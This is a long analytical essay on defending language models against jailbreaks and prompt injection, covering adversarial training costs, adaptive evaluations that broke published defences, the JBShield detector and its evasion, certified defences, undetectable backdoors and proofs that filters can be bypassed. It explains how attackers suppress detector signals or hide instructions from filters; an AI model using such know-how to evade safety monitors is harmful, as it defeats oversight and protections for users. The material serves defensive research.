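Adversarial training rarely stops attacks altogether, so its value depends on how much more computing power attackers need. Howe and colleagues measured the computing power used for attacks and for adversarial training as a percentage of that used to pre-train the model. On the spam task, an attack using 0.0001 percent succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training using 0.001 percent, the same attack succeeded less than 10 percent of the time.

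The defender therefore spent ten times the cost of one attack to cut the attack's success rate to a fifth or less. If pre-training cost $10 million, the adversarial training would cost $100 and each attack $10. An attacker trying one request after another would pay an average of $20 per success before the training and more than $100 after it. The defender pays only once, so by the attacker's second success, the training would have added more to the attacker's costs than the defender spent on it.

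This favourable ratio gets worse as both sides spend more. Howe's team calculated how much computing an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2 percent of the time as the defender trains for longer. The relationship is roughly

> attacker's computing ∝ (defender's computing)^s

with s below 1 for every model size they studied. If the defender doubles its training, the attacker can restore the old success rate without doubling its search. The defender fares even worse when the attack differs from the ones used in training.

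Attacking larger models took more computing for a given amount of adversarial training, which improved the defender's position. If this continues, attacks could eventually require more computing than defences. But this extrapolates from experiments in which the models mostly performed simple classification and the attacks usually had access to the weights. It also leaves out training methods that need less computing. Howe and colleagues note that attacking activations during training finds failures more efficiently than their text search, and could shift the balance towards the defender.

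Attackers can also switch to a method that needs less computing. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the computing needed to jailbreak half of a set of harmful requests. A gradient search needed about 20 times as much on the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as on the one with 0.5 billion, while trying familiar jailbreak templates at random needed only 2.8 times as much. Most of the twentyfold increase probably comes from the model's size, since each step of the search takes about 14 times as much computing on a model 14 times as large.

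Safety training can make one attack harder and another easier. In a version of Qwen3-4B with additional safety training, the success rate of rewritten requests fell from 98 to 75 percent, but the success rate of gradient search rose from 36 to 67 percent. A developer who had tested only rewritten requests would have counted this as an improvement.

### What the explanation was worth

Adversarial training needs an efficient way to generate a model's failures. Text search uses trial and error guided by gradients, while latent adversarial training adjusts the model's activations. Neither involves knowing why jailbreaks work. ReFAT does rely on an explanation of why they work, and Yu's results for Llama-3-8B give some idea of what that explanation added.

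Across the four kinds of text jailbreak, attacks succeeded on average 7.8 percent of the time against ReFAT, 9.0 percent against latent adversarial training and 9.2 percent against embedding-space training. Using the explanation cut computing by about nine-tenths and slightly improved robustness. The improvement was much larger against an attack that removes the refusal direction, which succeeded 10.4 percent of the time against ReFAT, 45.0 percent against latent adversarial training and 36.5 percent against embedding-space training. But that attack came from the same explanation, and a closed model's customers cannot carry it out.

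The choice of generator also affects how much the work could help attackers. Anyone who obtains a better text search, and has the access it needs, can use it to jailbreak models more effectively, while a program that adjusts activations produces nothing a customer could type into a chatbot. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the activation-based methods matched or beat R2D2's text search on average and used far less computing, so developers have little reason to train with the more dangerous text search. They still need text jailbreaks to test the finished model, because customers can send it text.

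## What knowledge of a defence gives an attacker

Attackers can study a defence as well as the model it protects. Anthropic has published the design of its classifiers, and academic researchers publish papers describing their own defences. If a defence fails once attackers know how it works, publishing its design weakens it. Researchers have measured the effect of revealing a defence more directly than the effect of explaining jailbreaks.

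### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have dealt with the same problem since the nineteenth century. One of the six requirements Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used" (quoted in Hall, Mundahl and Park, *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, 2025).

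A key is a short string of random digits that its owners can replace if it leaks. Someone who knows the design of a good cipher but not its 128-bit key can only guess, and at a trillion guesses a second, finding the key would take more than 10^18 years on average.

It is unclear what in a language model could serve as the key. An attacker doesn't need to learn a closed model's weights, which are the obvious candidate because they are secret and far longer than any key. AISI's automated search beat Anthropic's classifiers using only yes-or-no answers, and a jailbreak developed on one model sometimes works on another. Replacing the weights is also expensive, and a newly trained model may have the same weakness.

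A defence can also make a fresh random choice for each request, for instance by slightly altering the text before the model reads it. Attackers cannot predict the choice, but they can try again. If the random step stops a particular jailbreak nine times out of ten, someone who submits it 22 times has a 90 percent chance of getting through at least once. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) criticises random defences for this weakness.

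### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

The easiest way to test a defence is to run a stored collection of attacks against it. This is cheap, and other teams can repeat it, but whoever assembled the collection usually did so before the defence existed. In an adaptive evaluation, the testers study the defence, design attacks against it and revise them according to the results. The two methods measure different things:

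> Fixed test: the average of P(a beats D) over a stored list of attacks a
>
> Adaptive test: the highest P(a beats D) that the testers' search can find

The builders of a defence can lower the average success rate on a fixed list of jailbreaks by blocking attacks on that list, even if the best attack works as well as before. Suppose a defence blocks 990 of 1,000 stored jailbreaks and the other ten always work. The success rate on this fixed test is 1 percent, but an attacker who finds one of the ten will succeed every time. An adaptive test, in which testers tailor attacks to the defence, can also miss the best attack, so its result is only a lower bound on what attackers could achieve.

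Researchers learned this from image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing an image slightly. Attack programs find such changes by following gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that some published defences only made the gradients useless to these programs, and that once an attacker worked around this, the classifiers were as easy to fool as before. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke more defences by designing an attack on the weakest component of each.

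### *The Attacker Moves Second*

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers who defend language models have forgotten this lesson. The team, which included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Three of the defences rely on instructions in the prompt, three on further training, four on filters and two on keeping a secret from the attacker.

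Only two of the 12 defences are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. Attacks succeeded 98 percent of the time against one, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, and 100 percent of the time against the other, circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's activations on harmful material.

Ten of the 12 defences address prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads for someone else, such as a web page or an email. Most of the 12 were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. For seven of the prompt-injection defences, the team compared one standard attack template with an automated search that could make up to 800 attempts per task.

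| Defence | Gemini-2.5 Pro: template → search | GPT-5 Mini: template → search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% |
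| Model Armor (filter) | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% |
| MELON (hidden second task) | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% |

The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. Testing any defence on that model with that template would therefore have shown perfect protection, even if the defence did nothing. Some defences did help GPT-5 Mini against the search. Spotlighting, for example, cut the success rate from 75 to 47 percent. PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 74 to 39 percent.

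The attackers this study calls "adaptive" knew different amounts about the defences. In the attacks that used reinforcement learning, the attacking model received the section of each defence's paper that explains how it works. The automated search relied mostly on feedback, which included confidence scores when the defence was a filter. The human attackers knew the least. More than 500 people entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and they could see the model's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them whether a defence was in place.

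Those people nevertheless did better than the search. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 20 (69 percent). The comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search ran once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75 percent and the other two did worse than the search.

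Attacks on MELON give a more direct estimate of how much knowing a defence helps an attacker. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. It raises an alarm if the model takes the same action both times, because the instruction then probably came from the text the model was reading. The attacker is not supposed to know about the second task. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time with no knowledge of MELON and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge of the paper and the code. Secrecy therefore lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, but most attacks still succeeded.

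Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power, as security researchers normally do, and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. Their results therefore bear more on whether a defence is guaranteed to hold than on whether it deters attackers. They also left out defences that fix a model's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. Such defences suit only some tasks.

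### Later tests

Several teams have since reported defences that survive adaptive attacks. *AttriGuard* (2026) presents a defence against prompt injection that tries to establish what caused each of a model's actions. Its builders tested it with a method adapted from Nasr's, and found that raising the attacker's limit from 200 queries to 500 made attacks more successful against older defences but not against AttriGuard. *SpanGuard* (October 2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that adaptive attacks beat AttriGuard 9.7 percent of the time with one kind of search and 19.4 percent with another.

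Such figures depend heavily on the attacker. Nasr's search beat MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, 96 percent of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that six adaptive attacks succeeded only 12.5 percent of the time against one smaller model trained the same way and 5 percent against another. But the paper's figures imply that these attacks succeeded only about 32 and 14 percent of the time even with no defence, whereas Nasr's search succeeded 75 to 100 percent of the time. An adaptive test therefore needs to report the same attack's success rate against an undefended model.

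Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which checks each action against fixed rules outside the model. Progent reduced the success rate of a set of standard attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an attack designed with knowledge of Progent succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. The adapted attack was probably weak, since it did worse than the unadapted ones, and Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one handmade template on one small model.

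Progent's approach also has limited use against jailbreaks. A rule can stop a hijacked model from sending an email, whatever the model has read, but the harm from a jailbreak usually lies in the text of the answer. A defence has to judge that text to block it, and an attacker can try to fool the defence. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports that its jailbreak defence held up better than earlier ones under adaptive attack but still generally failed more often than it did on fixed prompts.

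### The rise, fall and repair of JBShield

*JBShield* is a useful test case because it starts from the premise that preventing jailbreaks requires understanding them. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) write that earlier defences did not last because of "an insufficient understanding of jailbreak mechanisms", so they first looked for an explanation of how jailbreaks work and then built a detector based on it.

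They found that the harm signal persists during a jailbreak, alongside a second signal that goes with complying. JBShield measures both signals at the last token of the prompt, each at a single layer of the model. It scores how closely the activations match a known pattern for harm and a known pattern for jailbreaks, and applies a simple rule:

> Flag the prompt if harm score ≥ T₁ and jailbreak score ≥ T₂

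The defender sets the thresholds T₁ and T₂ using examples that include 30 jailbreaks of the kind to be detected. When JBShield flags a prompt, a second component strengthens the harm signal and weakens the jailbreak signal so that the model answers safely.

On five open-weight models and nine kinds of jailbreak, the detector was 95 percent accurate on average, and the full system cut the attack success rate from 61 to 2 percent. Zhang and colleagues also tried attacks adapted to their defence, and none succeeded on Llama-3-8B.

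Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, got a very different result on the same model. Their attacker had white-box access to the model and knew the detector's patterns and thresholds. The weakness was that the detector's rule required both signals, so an attacker could escape detection by suppressing either one. Changing the number of examples used to set up the detector did not fix this. The adapted attack, run afresh against each version, succeeded between 44 and 64 percent of the time.

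| Defence | Attack | Success rate | Average search steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBShield's detector | The builders' own adapted attack | 0% | Not given |
| JBShield's detector | Aimed at refusal, ignoring the detector | 6.1% | Not given |
| JBShield's detector | Adapted to the detector | 53.4% | 39.6 |
| JBShield with its second component | Adapted to the detector | 30.7% | 39.6 |
| Rebuilt detector | Adapted to JBShield | 0% | 39.6 |
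| Rebuilt detector | Adapted to the rebuilt detector | 7.0% | 514.5 |

These percentages leave out requests for which the search produced no candidate. Out of 100 harmful requests, the attack that ignored the detector succeeded on six and the adapted attack on 47. A third attack, which targeted only the detector and did not use the refusal direction, also succeeded on 47. In this experiment, nearly all the improvement came from knowing the defence, and knowing how the model represents refusal added nothing measurable.

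Derya and Sunar then looked for traces that their own attack left behind. It had hidden the signal at the layer where JBShield looks, but the signal partly reappeared at later layers. Their rebuilt detector therefore takes 15 readings, at three layers and five tokens, of how closely the activations align with the refusal direction. It compares them with the readings for ordinary prompts:

> distance = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

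Here f is the list of 15 readings, μ is their average over known prompts, and Σ describes how the readings usually vary, individually and together. The detector measures a prompt's distance from typical harmless prompts and from typical harmful ones, and raises an alarm if even the smaller distance is unusually large. It can be set up without any examples of jailbreaks.

A new detector caught all 164 prompts that had been made to beat JBShield. An attacker with full knowledge of the new detector succeeded 7 percent of the time and needed 13 times as many steps, because hiding from the detector and suppressing refusal move the activations in opposite directions. But most of these attacks hit a 600-step limit, so an attacker allowed more steps might succeed more often.

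The rebuilt detector is also worse than JBShield at catching some ordinary jailbreaks. It caught 58 percent of those that a second language model had rewritten into natural-sounding requests, while JBShield caught 77 percent. An attacker who knew this could use a rewriting program instead of the elaborate search. The detector's threshold is set to flag about 5 percent of ordinary prompts, which is 100 times the rate at which Anthropic's production system refuses ordinary traffic.

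JBShield's explanation may well be right, since other researchers have also found that the harm signal survives many jailbreaks. But it described the attacks people were making at the time, and it did not rule out that an attacker who knew a detector was reading the signal could suppress it. A defender who relies on an explanation therefore also needs a reason to think that attackers cannot change what it describes.

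### The argument over secrecy

One response is to keep defences secret. Hall and colleagues grant that this can work, because an attacker who does not know the design has to discover it first. The experiments with MELON and JBShield both support this. A company that aims to deter attackers benefits from making their work harder, and it loses little by withholding details such as its thresholds.

The objection to secrecy is that it also hides mistakes. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that companies update closed models without announcing it, and that a product may contain several filters that outsiders cannot examine separately. Researchers then cannot tell which version they tested or which part stopped an attack. A test that overstates how well a defence works may also go unnoticed. For example, a defence that filters answers with a model similar to the one that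 grades them can score almost perfectly and still miss whatever the grader misses.

Secrecy also makes recent progress harder to interpret. Rando, writing on ICLR Blogposts, credits that progress mostly to complex closed systems. An outsider who fails to jailbreak a product cannot easily tell whether the company has fixed the underlying weakness or only made it harder to find.

Because JBShield's builders had published a description of the detector, other researchers could find the flaw and propose a replacement. A company using the same design in secret might still be relying on the original 0 percent figure. But publication does not guarantee such scrutiny. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the flaws that are found.

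A company can also show its defences only to selected testers. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human attackers the details of any defence they are testing. OpenAI did something like this when AISI tested GPT-5.6. AISI's testers may also have been more skilled than outsiders, so it is unclear how much the extra information contributed to their success. Companies catch more mistakes this way than with complete secrecy, but the public has to trust the testers, and someone must decide what they may publish.

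### What a secret defence can buy

The strongest kind of guarantee has to cover attackers who know how the defence works, because a company cannot count on keeping the design secret. Employees change jobs, researchers publish, and attackers can infer a good deal from a system's responses. A defence that fails once people understand it therefore did not provide that guarantee, even before anyone broke it.

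MELON may still have slowed attackers down. In Nasr's competition, 11.1 percent of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini without MELON and 0.4 percent with it, which raises the average from about nine submissions per success to about 250. On one setting of GPT-5, however, the success rate rose slightly with MELON, from 1.9 to 2.4 percent. Someone typing by hand might give up before making 250 attempts, and a company that closes accounts after a few dozen suspicious requests would probably stop them sooner. But a program that can make hundreds of attempts unnoticed would hardly be delayed.

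Secrecy therefore helps less when attackers can freely test their guesses. Hiding the design of Anthropic's classifiers would probably have done little to stop AISI's search. A limit on the number of blocked requests would have done more, and would work even if every attacker knew about it.

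## Could a complete solution be public and still hold?

In the strictest sense, a system is "solved" if no attacker in class A, with resources of at most B, can obtain harmful output with probability above e. Suppose A includes people who have the system's weights and have read every paper on why jailbreaks work. Publishing this knowledge then cannot raise the chances of anyone with those resources above e, because attackers who already have it cannot exceed e.

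The condition could hold because no jailbreak exists, or because finding one costs more than B, as with the key to a good cipher. Protection that depends on cost is more fragile, because an intelligence agency that could spend ten times B might find a jailbreak and leak it, and then anyone could use it for the price of a query. B therefore has to exceed the budget of the richest attacker who might share a jailbreak.

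Publishing the solution could still help attackers against other models that share the weakness and have not been fixed. How much it helps depends on how much the solution reveals about the weakness, and the guarantees researchers have proved so far reveal very little.

### A guarantee that survives publication

The clearest example is an image recognition method from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). It works with any program that sorts images into classes, such as a neural network that names the object in a photograph. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the program on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise changes each pixel value by an amount drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s.

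Let pA be the probability that the program gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to the image smaller than R can alter the final answer, where

> R = (s/2) × (F(pA) − F(pB))

F is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the average. For example, F(0.5) is 0 and F(0.9) is about 1.28. If s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then

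> R = 0.25 × (1.28 − (−1.28)) ≈ 0.64

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. With an R of 0.64, an attacker can change one pixel by up to about 163 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or 100 pixels by about 16 each, without affecting the answer.

The guarantee works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen's team calculated the most that such a shift could change any program's answers. In the example, if 90 percent of copies originally get the same answer, at least 75 percent still get it after a change of size 0.3. The share can't fall to half, where the majority may switch, until the change reaches 0.64.

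The proof assumes nothing about the program, so a defender can use it without knowing why the program makes mistakes. It also holds against an attacker who knows the program, the noise level and the proof. Resubmitting the same image does little to help the attacker, because each answer already averages over many random choices. The defender can make an unlucky sample as unlikely as they want by using more copies. The theorem also gives no one a new way to fool programs that lack this protection.

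This security comes at a high price in accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each size of change:

| Size of change | Images with a correct, guaranteed answer | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Cohen's team also proved that nobody can enlarge R using only s, pA and pB. For any larger change, some program with the same probabilities would give a different answer. A defender who wants a wider guarantee from this kind of noise therefore has to know more about the program. Understanding how the program works could help with that, though the basic guarantee does not require it.

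### From pixels to words

This method does not carry over directly to jailbreaks. A program can add 0.1 to a pixel's brightness but not to a word. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* that normally distributed noise is not well defined on a vocabulary of separate tokens. Attackers also have no reason to keep their changes small. Translating a request into another language may replace every token without changing the request's meaning.

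*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) obtains a guarantee for text by considering only attackers who add tokens to a request. Its procedure, erase-and-check, deletes up to d tokens in every way the chosen type of attack allows. It then runs a safety filter on the original input and each shortened version, and blocks the request if the filter flags any of them.

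Suppose an attacker adds 20 tokens to the end of a request that the filter would normally flag. When the procedure deletes the last 20 tokens, it recovers the plain request and the filter flags it. The defender doesn't need to know why the extra text would have fooled the model. The share of harmful requests guaranteed to be caught equals the share that the filter catches without any attack. That share was 92 percent with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100 percent with a small classifier trained for the task. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the system let through 97 percent of harmless requests using Llama 2 and 98 percent using the classifier.

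The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add text. For a 100-token input and d = 20, the procedure needs 20 extra checks if the added text comes at the end, and about 2,000 if it can be a single block anywhere. If the attacker can scatter the added tokens, there are more than 5 × 10^20 ways to delete exactly 20 of the 100 tokens, so nobody could run all the checks.

Rewording is a more basic problem for erase-and-check. The guarantee treats a reworded request as a new one, and covers it only if the filter flags the new wording as harmful. Erase-and-check keeps added text from hiding a request the filter would otherwise flag, but it doesn't make the filter better at detecting harmful requests.

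Cheng and colleagues allow the attacker to replace tokens as well. Their system repeatedly hides a random part of the request, judges what remains and takes a majority vote. If the request has N tokens, the attacker changes r of them and each sample keeps k, the share of samples that contain no changed token is

> q = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from N. These samples are the same as they would have been without the attack. The majority is safe if it would survive even when every other sample switched sides, which requires pA − pB > 2(1 − q).

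Suppose each sample keeps 10 tokens out of 100. To guarantee the verdict against six changed tokens, the model has to judge about 98 percent of the ten-token fragments correctly. With seven changed tokens, more than half of the samples contain at least one, so no level of accuracy is enough. Showing the model more of the request would make judging easier but weaken the guarantee. If each sample keeps half the tokens or more, a single changed token can appear in enough of them to overturn the vote. Cheng's team reports guarantees against an average of 14.6 changes while keeping 70 percent of the tokens. These results contradict the team's own proof, so they are not good evidence of what the method can achieve.

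SmoothLLM uses another kind of vote. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and goes with the majority of the model's responses. If each copy independently has an 80 percent chance of disabling the jailbreak, a majority of 11 copies will disable it 98.8 percent of the time. But the guarantee depends on having grounds for the 80 percent figure. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) bases the guarantee on the assumption that a jailbreak stops working whenever at least k characters of the added text change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) objects that this is rarely true, since success rates fall gradually as more characters change, and replaces the assumption with a probability estimated from existing attacks.

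Both versions depend on a property of jailbreaks that attackers can alter. Someone who knows about SmoothLLM can look for a jailbreak that still works when misspelled, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Erase-and-check avoids this problem because its guarantee depends only on what the defence does to the input. A guarantee can hold after publication only if attackers can't change whether its assumptions are true. The same standard applies to newer proposals such as *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), which offers a general analysis of smoothing defences and a method that needs only black-box access to the model.

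### Stopping an attack without identifying it

Theoretical work on backdoors also bears on whether defenders have to understand what they are defending against. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that a model's maker plants to control certain outputs later. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proved that a maker can sometimes hide a backdoor so well that nobody could detect it without breaking standard encryption.

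Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove such a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

Their introductory example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To add 30 and 50, the defender picks a random number, say 17, and has the program compute 30 + 17 = 47, 50 − 17 = 33 and 47 + 33 = 80. All three steps are correct about 61 percent of the time (0.85³). The defender can make an error increasingly unlikely by repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer, without ever finding out which inputs the program gets wrong.

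Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to models that predict labels. Informally, their result is:

A defender can get accurate predictions that are essentially the same whether or not the model has a backdoor, if the model is accurate on average and the true labels nearly follow a rule of a known, simple kind.

The permitted rules include linear and polynomial functions and some shallow decision trees. For a linear rule, the defender can work out an input's label from the model's outputs on other inputs. The defender picks those inputs at random so that each looks ordinary, which means a backdoor that affects only rare inputs will seldom interfere. Randomized smoothing would fail because it uses only inputs close to the original, and the maker could have corrupted the model's outputs on all of them without noticeably reducing its overall accuracy.

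The defender needs only black-box access and can check the model's average accuracy. But it must assume something about the true labels, and Goldwasser's team proved that no method can work without such an assumption.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study defences that are almost entirely public. The defender publishes a model and a rule for flagging suspicious inputs, and keeps only a random string secret. The attacker studies both and then submits questions. The defence succeeds if the model answers most of them correctly, or if the rule flags them at a noticeably different rate from ordinary questions. For classification, in which each question has one right answer, they proved that at least one of two things exists for every task a model can learn efficiently:

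> 1. a defence of this kind that withstands every attacker who has far less computing power than the defender, or
> 2. an attack that fools every defender who has far less computing power than the attacker, and that those defenders cannot tell apart from ordinary questions.

"Far less" means less than about the square root. A defender that used 10^26 operations would be safe only from attackers using fewer than about 10^13, which a laptop can perform within minutes. The theorem also doesn't establish which of the two exists for a given task. So a developer could not rely on this result to protect a safety classifier, even though sorting requests into harmful and harmless is a classification task.

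Gluch and colleagues also constructed a task with many valid answers in which any fixed, published model fails, but a defender can succeed by doing extra computing after it receives each question. Encryption hides how difficult a question is, so a fixed model cannot detect when one goes beyond what it learned in training. The successful defender computes a valid answer from the encrypted question without decrypting it. It treats attacks and ordinary questions alike, and the extra computing is roughly the square root of what it used in training. The proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions. The researchers relate the result to experiments in which language models resisted attacks better when they had more time to reason, but their defender performs a separate calculation rather than reasoning for longer.

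Both results are counterexamples to the general idea behind the first premise, that a defender must understand an attack to stop it. Goldwasser's defender doesn't know where the backdoor is, and Gluch's doesn't know which questions are attacks. But both know a great deal about the right answers. Goldwasser's defender knows what kind of rule they follow, and Gluch's knows how to compute them.

Nobody has comparable knowledge about requests to a chatbot. A defender would need to replace a dangerous chemistry question with random harmless ones whose answers together determine whether to refuse, and no known method does this. The averaging also works only because backdoors affect few inputs, whereas a universal jailbreak works on many kinds of request. These theorems protect against wrong answers, but a jailbreak usually obtains a correct answer that the developer wanted to withhold. A defender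 therefore needs a precise account of which answers are acceptable as well as which are true.

### Proofs that some jailbreaks will remain

Other theorists have tried to prove that a complete solution is impossible. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, divide each prompt into a concept, such as a particular weapon, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker can change the query but not the concept. Their theorem, titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable", depends on three main assumptions:

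- The concept alone determines which answers are possible.
- Safety training makes harmful answers less likely but does not eliminate them.
- By changing the query, the attacker can shift the model's probabilities towards harmful answers by a distance d.

They count a prompt as a jailbreak if the total probability of a harmful answer is at least p, so the attacker needs at most about 1/p attempts on average to get one. They then prove that

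> P(the attacker can find a jailbreak) ≥ 1 − g × (1 − N(a + d√(n − 1)))

Here n is the number of possible answers, N is the normal distribution function, and a increases with the number of harmful answers. The probability is over the models that training might produce. The factor g measures how strongly training concentrates those models in the safest region, compared with an even spread over all possible behaviours.

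The result depends heavily on g. Suppose there are 10,001 possible answers, 111 of them harmful, with p = 0.01 and d = 0.01. If g is 1, the attacker can find a jailbreak with a probability of at least 98 percent. If g is 10, the lower bound is 78 percent, and if g is above about 44, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Safety training aims to make g large, and with thousands of possible answers, even moderate concentration could make it very large. The theorem shows that weak safety training leaves jailbreaks, which is a much more limited claim than its title suggests.

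A developer can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by making its second assumption false. Filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, may leave a model with few or no useful harmful answers to give. The theorem also applies only to the model itself, so a separate classifier could still block its output. A jailbreak with p = 0.01 may still take 100 attempts to work, and a company that monitors accounts might notice them.

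Su and colleagues used their analysis to improve safety training. Preference optimisation normally penalises a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which helps to preserve harmful answers. For harmful requests, they instead penalised the model for moving too far from how its earlier version responded when the same request came with a reminder to behave ethically. Average attack success fell from 42.0 to 37.0 percent on one set of requests and from 28.4 to 20.9 percent on another, with a slight loss in conversation quality. Defenders thus gained modestly from a theoretical explanation, but the result is far from a solution.

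Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, studied filters that sit outside a model and cannot see its internal workings. Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which a sender can create quickly but nobody can open without a long calculation. If such puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model that an attacker can jailbreak using prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell apart from the harmless ones. Only the model has time to solve the puzzle and uncover the hidden instruction, so the filter cannot block these prompts without also blocking harmless ones.

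They proved similar results for filters that read the model's replies and for filters that rewrite prompts. The theorem about rewriting depends on watermarks, hidden patterns in generated text that survive editing.

| Type of filter | Main assumptions | How a practical defence could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks harmful prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist, and the filter is much faster than the model | Use a filter with as much computing power as the model, or read the model's activations |
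| Blocks harmful replies, even with more computing power than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist, and harm is very hard to judge from the reply | Target harms that an expert can recognise in the text |
| Rewrites prompts | A watermark can survive the filter's edits | Make edits that no watermark survives |

The theorem about replies is the least relevant to the worst jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that subtly excludes certain clients, a harm that may become clear only later. But a specialist can recognise usable instructions for a chemical weapon, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that filtering replies is trivial when harm is easy to judge.

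Their theorem about prompts is more relevant because companies do use small filters to protect large models. But it proves only that some model has this weakness. In an earlier version of the work, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), the team conceded that their constructed model may behave in a contrived way. The model has a mode in which it looks for a hidden puzzle, solves it and follows the instruction inside, and a developer has no reason to build such a model deliberately.

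Small experiments suggest that ordinary models share the weakness to some extent. Of 1,097 public jailbreaks, 34 percent got past one open-weight filter and 79 percent got past another. When the researchers disguised the prompts so that reading them took extra work, between 66 and 88 percent got past the first filter, while the second filter's rate changed much less. These filters are far smaller than the ones that protect leading commercial models, so the percentages are weak evidence about those systems. The proof about prompt filters constructs an attack, as some other impossibility proofs do, so the theory is dual-use.

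OpenAI's two-stage monitor is partly exposed to this problem. Its slower reasoning model may have enough computing power to uncover a hidden request, but it receives only what the fast classifier passes on. Classifiers that read activations, which both OpenAI and Anthropic use, are a more promising defence. If a model has to uncover a hidden instruction before following it, the instruction may leave a trace in the model's activations, and a small classifier could look for that trace without having to uncover the instruction itself. Ball and colleagues likewise conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals, and that government auditors should have such access. Their theorem leaves open whether such a defence would work, since an attacker might also find a way to hide the trace.

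## Publishing, withholding and models that cannot be repaired

No safeguard in use would meet the strict definition of "solved", so people who learn why one fails have to decide whether to publish what they know. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out what determines whether publishing such research increases or reduces misuse. They consider only security and leave out other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and outside scrutiny of laboratories.

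### What tips the balance

Publishing knowledge gives attackers little if they would have discovered it themselves or heard it from one another anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject one common version of this argument, that a rival team will soon publish the same result. They suggest that researchers ask which rule they would want the whole field to follow, because any team could make the rival-team argument.

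Attackers also have to find a paper, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out before they can use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, so the skill has spread well beyond hobbyists and researchers. Knowing how a defence works can also help attackers, as JBShield's published design did.

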